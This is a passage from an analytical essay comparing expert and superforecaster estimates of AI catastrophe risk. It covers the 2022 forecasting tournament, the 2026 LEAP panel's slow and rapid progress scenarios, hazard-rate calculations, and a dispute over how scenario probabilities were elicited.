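The Forecasting Research Institute also measured accuracy by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, and got a different result. The five AI experts who did best on this measure gave a median forecast of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. In its 2023 announcement, the institute reports the same pattern for every source of risk.

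These two results can both be true. Suppose skill at predicting other people correlates at 0.3 with short-run accuracy and at −0.3 with forecasts of risk. If nothing else connects accuracy with forecasts of risk, the correlation between them would be 0.3 × −0.3, or −0.09. With 110 people, chance alone often produces a correlation that large, so the institute could easily have missed it. Even if it exists, it is too weak to settle much, because accuracy would explain less than 1% of the variation in forecasts of risk.

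Superforecasters may have led in reciprocal scoring simply because they know one another's views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computers that might have experiences of their own, similarly cautions that its respondents who predicted their peers well may simply have guessed which institutions and communities the others came from. It concludes that this kind of accuracy may reveal little about whether a person's own views are right.

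Some forecasters with strong records are more worried than the superforecasters. A reader of the 2023 announcement noticed that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in a forecasting competition run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that their interest in the result may have made them more likely to notice the pattern. This evidence is about as informative as the result for the five experts with the best reciprocal scores, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

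### What the questions for 2030 can settle

Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Those related to AI include whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, how much the United States spends on computer research, what share of its GDP comes from software and information services, and how many people in developed countries are in the labour force. Others cover global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, the use of nuclear weapons and the number of deadly public health emergencies. The institute can then check whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead have distinctive views about the long run.

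The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 can also be checked, but the most likely outcome, no catastrophe, would barely help to choose between them. The superforecasters' median probability of catastrophe was 0.01% and the AI experts' was 0.35%, which imply probabilities of 99.99% and 99.65% that none occurs. Dividing the first of these by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.003. A ratio of 1 would favour neither forecast, and a higher ratio would favour the superforecasters' more strongly.

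1. If the superforecasters are right, the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe is 99.99%.
2. If the experts are right, it is 99.65%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999 ÷ 0.9965, or 1.0034, in favour of the superforecasters.
4. A person who began 2023 with equal confidence in the two forecasts has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 1.0034 and converting back to a probability gives 50.09%.

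Eight years without a catastrophe would therefore change this person's confidence in either forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The evidence would favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1 only after about 880 such periods in a row, or some 7,000 years, assuming the danger stayed the same. A catastrophe would favour the experts by 35 to 1 and raise this person's confidence in their forecast from 50% to 97%.

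The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 would only slightly help show which group was more accurate. If we started with 50% confidence in the superforecasters' forecast for each date, it would raise that confidence to 51.1% for 2050 and 52.7% for 2100. The increases are small because even someone who gives a 12% chance of catastrophe thinks there is an 88% chance of none.

The question of whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will be a better test. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he has affirmed it by then, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If not, it will favour the superforecasters by 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, even that second result carries about 25 times as much evidence as the absence of a catastrophe. But the question only tests forecasts of when AGI arrives,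 and most of the disagreement about 2100 is over what happens afterwards.

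## How a panel in 2026 answered for the same three dates

In 2026 the institute put nearly the same question about AI catastrophe to a new set of experts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel's first results, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

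The panel's ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants answered for 2030, 2050 and 2100, first assuming one pace of AI progress up to 2030 and then another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

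| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but understates the difference for 2030. Its summary doesn't include superforecaster medians for this question or figures for a middle scenario.

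### What counts as slow or rapid

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out three scenarios for the end of 2030. The ninth wave's brief descriptions of slow and rapid progress match those in the paper. The scenarios cover what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it for those things.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Nearly all jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
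| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Quick improvements to existing technology | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels good enough for major prizes |
| Household robots | Slow, and only in some homes | As fast as most people, in any US home | Faster than most people, in any home in the world |

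Forecasters had to choose the scenario that best matched overall, so "slow" also includes futures with less progress than the table describes. A reader commenting on a later critique of the survey thought even the slow scenario included too much progress, and noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

### Comparison with the 2022 forecasts

Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a lower forecast for 2100 than the tournament's AI experts, who gave 12% without assuming any particular pace. For 2050, these two forecasts were both 5%. Assuming slow progress, LEAP's experts gave 2% for 2100, close to the 2.13% given by the tournament's superforecasters.

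Forecasts for 2030 rose between 2022 and 2026. The 2026 panel's 1% under rapid progress is almost three times the tournament experts' 0.35%, although it covers a period only a little over half as long. The panel's 0.08% under slow progress is eight times the superforecasters' 2022 figure.

If an expert thinks faster progress is more dangerous, their overall forecast should fall between their forecasts for slow and rapid progress. If this holds for every expert, the group's median overall forecast for 2100 must lie between the medians for those two scenarios, 2% and 10%. LEAP's experts as a group were therefore probably less worried about the century as a whole than the tournament's AI experts.

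Different people answered the two surveys, so LEAP's lower forecasts need not mean that anyone became less worried. The tournament's AI experts were volunteers, many with links to effective altruism, whereas the institute chose LEAP's experts for their prominence. Self-selection among the volunteers seems a likelier reason for the difference than LEAP's inclusion of many economists and policy specialists. On questions about AI progress, LEAP's four kinds of expert differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce, though the institute has not published a similar comparison for the risk questions.

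The ninth wave also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert put the total risk by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share was about 30%. A 2% risk from AI would then imply a total of nearly 7%, so the other risks add up to roughly five percentage points in both scenarios. The experts apparently did not expect rapid progress to change those other risks much. Some of them doubted that AI risk can be separated from other risks, because they expected AI to play a part in almost any future catastrophe.

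### Yearly risk with the pace of progress fixed

Converting these medians into hazard rates, counting from 1 June 2026, gives:

| AI progress up to 2030 | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.017% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In the AI experts' 2022 forecasts, the yearly risk of catastrophe rose nearly sixfold after 2030. In the 2026 panel's forecasts for rapid progress, it stayed at about 0.2% until 2050 and then roughly halved.

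The rise in the 2022 forecasts could reflect uncertainty about when sufficiently dangerous AI would arrive. The rise disappears in forecasts that assume rapid progress, which is consistent with this explanation because that assumption removes most of the uncertainty.

The result is fairly robust to rounding. If the median for 2030 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the yearly risk would have doubled after 2030. It would have risen sixfold only if the median had been below 0.2%.

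If anything, the early rate is too high for this explanation. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of the years before then would have weaker systems and should be safer than the years after. Perhaps the experts expected dangerous systems well before the end of 2030, or thought the years of fastest change would be the worst. Or some may have written 1% because it felt like a suitably small number.

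The slow forecasts are harder to explain by timing alone. If the pace of progress affected only the date at which dangerous AI arrives, slow progress would push the risk towards the end of the century. Yet in both scenarios about half of the risk by 2100 comes before the end of 2050. No single delay fits the numbers either:

1. With slow progress, the cumulative risk reaches 1% by the end of 2050. With rapid progress, it reaches 1% by the end of 2030, which is 20 years earlier.
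2. With slow progress, it reaches 2% by the end of 2100. With rapid progress, and a constant yearly risk from 2031 to 2050, it reaches 2% in late 2035, which is 65 years earlier.

So the experts must have thought that slow progress would make AI safer as well as delay it. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Expected timelines can explain the jump in risk after 2030 in the earlier forecasts, but the pace of progress also seems to change how dangerous experts think AI will be once it arrives.

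Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and the forecasts include the effects of those differences. The institute says that its questions "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress. Asking people about both scenarios together may also have encouraged them to give clearly different answers.

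The forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension didn't meet the question's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can act before mass deaths occur.

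### What remains when the timelines agree

In the eighth wave, a month earlier, the panel's experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about AGI. Both groups' medians imply roughly a 40% chance of it by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AGI arrives this century, the experts see a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The tournament's AI experts had given a similar figure for 2050, 46%, so most of the convergence since 2022 comes from the superforecasters. The definitions of AGI and the participants differ between the two surveys, but another question in the eighth wave avoids both problems. It was first asked in the summer of 2025 and concerned how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average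 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap in nine months.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. They expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

In the tournament, the groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 differed roughly sevenfold, and different AGI timelines accounted for a factor of 2.2 in that gap. That factor is now close to one, so any remaining gap must come mainly from how much risk each group attaches to AGI.

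The published figures don't show whether such a gap still exists. In 2022, the tournament superforecasters' probability of catastrophe by 2050 was 3.6% of their probability of AGI. If the same ratio held for LEAP's superforecasters, a little over a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 would imply about a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, twice the 2022 figure. The tournament experts' ratio of 10.9%, applied to LEAP's 40%, would give 4.4%. Both results fall within the 1% to 5% range for LEAP's experts, who could therefore be close to either tournament group in how dangerous they think AGI is.

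The two sides in the follow-up study nearly agreed about AI's abilities by 2100 but disagreed about its dangers, which is a reason to expect that some gap remains.

Superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster more likely than experts or the public did. The ninth wave asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Expecting such an event is consistent with doubting that AI will kill 800 million people, which is 16 million times this question's threshold of 50 deaths.

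### Whether the scenarios can be combined

Getting a single forecast from LEAP's figures requires a probability for each scenario, which the panel's first report seems to supply. The report originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress, which would leave 49% for moderate progress.

Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress. The answers are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

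The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of panellists to say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected vote share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute planned to score answers by their squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. A forecaster who had the same view of the panel but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

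Few people probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The scenario description ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the wording of its report. Karger defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepted that the criticism applied to only one of the 18 questions, but thought the institute should have asked for the probability directly and added a second question that it could score. That seems right, since asking for the probability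 doesn't conflict with scoring forecasts.

The dispute over the likelihood of rapid progress has a fairly small effect on the overall risk of catastrophe. If moderate progress carries a 4.5% risk by 2100, halfway between the slow and rapid figures on a logarithmic scale, then weights of 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid progress give an overall risk of about 5%. Cutting the weight on rapid progress to 4%, and moving the difference to moderate progress, gives about 4%. The assumed figure for moderate progress matters more. Depending on where it falls between 2% and 10%, the 5% result could be anything from about 4% to 8%. The weights are also from 2025, and the panel's expectations have risen since then.

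### Higher figures for smaller disasters

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed a separate group of 272 experts in late 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Each of those probabilities is over ten times LEAP's forecast for 2030 with rapid progress, and over 100 times its forecast with slow progress.

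Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. According to the post *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the MIT study's definition covered outcomes with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A million deaths is about 1/800 of the tournament's threshold, and an outcome could meet the MIT definition without killing anyone.

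LEAP's question about smaller harm events is a closer match, since it also has a $100 billion threshold. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance of coming by 2031. These imply about a 16% chance by 2031. If each of the MIT study's 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks are surely not independent, because one cyberattack could count under several headings. Still, the MIT experts seem to have been more pessimistic or to have applied a looser standard.

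Losses that build up gradually could explain some of this. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even with slow AI progress, so the total over five years would easily pass $100 billion. AI would cause only part of that, but an expert who added up such losses could reach the MIT study's threshold without imagining any single disaster.

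LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, asked experts about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the rapid scenario, their median forecast for economic growth in rich countries in 2050 was 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Like the tournament's superforecasters, they could imagine extremely capable AI without explosive growth. The paper contains no new forecasts of catastrophe.

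They also expected rapid progress to save lives. Their median forecasts for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 were 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. If that difference held every year from 2031 to 2100, rapid progress would save about 80 million lives. The eight extra percentage points of catastrophe risk by 2100, multiplied by the 800 million deaths that a catastrophe would cause at minimum, equal 64 million expected deaths. Both totals are incomplete, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, and these three diseases are only a small part of what better medicine might prevent.
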